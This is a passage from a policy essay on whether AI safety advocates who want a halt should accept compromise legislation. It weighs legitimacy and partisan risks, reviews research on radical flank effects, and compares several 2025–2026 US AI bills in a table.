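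All three groups also back partial steps. PauseAI's American branch campaigned for SB 1047 and against the 2025 moratorium. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) recommends that governments build an "off switch", the technical and legal ability to stop dangerous development, before they have agreed to use it. In Britain, ControlAI asked members of Parliament to support binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which Labour had already promised and which is a much smaller step than a ban.

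These groups can accept a limited measure if it makes a halt easier to carry out. They object to calling such a measure enough, because politicians might then go no further. They think *w* in the earlier formula is close to zero for anything short of a halt, so they judge an offer almost entirely by its effect on the next offer.

Advocates can refuse to compromise on a policy and still work with a particular government. ControlAI says it is "strictly non-partisan" and briefs lawmakers from both parties. Other advocates start from what a government already wants. Brundage wrote *AI Policy Considerations for the Trump Administration* before Trump's second administration had published an AI policy. He accepted the administration's goal of American leadership and suggested safety measures that could fit it, including a federal safety law "that preempts a growing patchwork of state laws". He said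 that listing an idea didn't mean endorsing it.

### The charge of lending legitimacy

Some people object to working with a leader even when the terms are good, because the leader benefits from the association. Trump can already cite the White House Accord, signed by six companies, as evidence that the country doesn't need a binding law. If well-known safety advocates praised it, senators who want to avoid the subject would have a better excuse to do so.

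Working closely with one leader can also tie a cause to that leader's party. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave American students descriptions of generous or strict welfare programmes. When he told them which party supported a programme, liberal and conservative students mostly followed their own party, even if the programme went against their usual views. Voters who have not thought much about AI audits could react the same way to "Trump's AI law" or "the Democrats' AI law". However, the students were judging invented programmes, and real voters also hear arguments from both sides.

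A reply to the first objection is that presidents hold power whether or not advocates speak to them. Margalit regarded Stalin's government as cruel but defended Churchill's alliance with it against Hitler. By his standard, we should ask what an agreement helps a government do. A system for warning China about AI accidents wouldn't help its government oppress anyone. An agreement that gave its police better surveillance tools might, and advocates should refuse it even if it also limited superintelligence.

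Advocates can reduce the partisan risk by supporting bills with sponsors from both parties and praising the terms instead of the politician. State AI laws already have defenders in both parties, since DeSantis and Newsom each attacked Trump's executive order. The risk is harder to reduce in a campaign like Guerreschi's, which offers Trump a historic reputation in exchange for a treaty. Advocates have to decide whether the treaty would be worth adding to Trump's prestige.

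### Do radical demands help moderates?

When one group demands a halt to AI development, audits might seem reasonable by comparison, or the public might start to see everyone who worries about AI as an extremist. Sociologists call these positive and negative radical flank effects. Herbert Haines developed the idea in a 1984 study of the American civil rights movement. He found that outside donations to moderate Black organisations rose as more radical groups became prominent in the 1960s.

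Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested the effect in two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group whose tactics or aims were either moderate or radical. They supported the moderate group more when the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderate group looked less extreme by comparison. Radical aims alone did not produce the effect.

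Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, and people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group that missed the protest, so other news in the same weeks could explain some of the change.

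Other studies found that extreme or violent tactics hurt a cause or gave it no overall advantage. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments with 3,399 people and found that extreme protest reduced support for the movement behind it. Omar Wasow (2020) used rainfall, which makes riots less likely, to estimate that violent protests in the United States in April 1968 moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percent. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) compared 106 nonviolent campaigns against governments and found that an armed group fighting for the same cause gave them no overall advantage.

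Most of this research concerns radical tactics, but PauseAI, MIRI and ControlAI are radical mainly in their demands, which they promote by publishing books, holding legal protests and writing to legislators. Judging by Simpson and colleagues' results, the demand for a halt probably has little effect on public support for groups that want audits. An activist who attacked a data centre would be more likely to affect that support, and could damage the whole cause. None of these studies measured the response of legislators, who decide whether a Senate compromise succeeds.

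California's experience is consistent with a positive effect, since Newsom vetoed the strong bill and then signed the weaker one. But by the time he signed, he had also received a year of expert advice and faced much less industry opposition, so we can't tell how much the contrast between the bills helped.

### Tests for an offer

The first test is whether later leaders can reverse the parts of a compromise that turn out badly. An expiry date makes this easier. If Congress had passed the June draft in December 2026, states would have regained their powers in December 2029 without a vote, although the federal duties would have lapsed at the same time. The summary of the July bill gives no expiry date. If a court struck down the bill's transparency duties, its preemption of state law could remain in force without them, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* warns. Congress could prevent this by adding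 one sentence that ends the preemption if the duties are struck down.

Advocates should also check whether an offer blocks later action, especially through vague wording. The White House framework would displace state laws that impose an "undue burden", and Just Security argues that this leaves it very unclear which laws would survive. Companies could challenge almost any new state rule in court. The FRONTIER Act's list of three areas is easier to apply than the "undue burden" test.

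The last test is whether the measure builds capacity, such as trained inspectors, reliable evidence and an agency with legal powers. Advocates need these whether they want a halt or audits.

| Offer | Can later leaders reverse it? | Does it block later action? | Does it build capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, by state law | Only new city and county rules | Published safety plans and incident reports |
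| 2025 moratorium, final version | It expires after five years | Yes, in states that seek the grants | No |
| June 2026 draft | It expires after three years | State laws on developing models | Audits and $300 million for a federal testing centre |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Only by a new federal law | New state duties in three areas | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Only by a new federal law | Only weaker state laws | The same, plus disclosure of recursive self-improvement |
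| White House Accord | Yes, companies can leave | Not legally | Auditors chosen by the companies |

Trahan's November outline does best on these tests but may be the hardest to pass. The July bill is a closer decision. It would create federal powers that no state can provide, including the power to suspend a dangerous model, in exchange for giving up fairly weak state rules.

Advocates who are short of time may still have reason to reject the July bill. If Trump signed it in July 2027 and the Commerce Department met its 180-day deadline, the main federal rules would be ready around the end of that year. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. By accepting the bill, advocates who expect a crisis in 2027 would give up laws already in force for rules that might arrive too late, unless Congress kept the state laws in place until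 the federal rules began.
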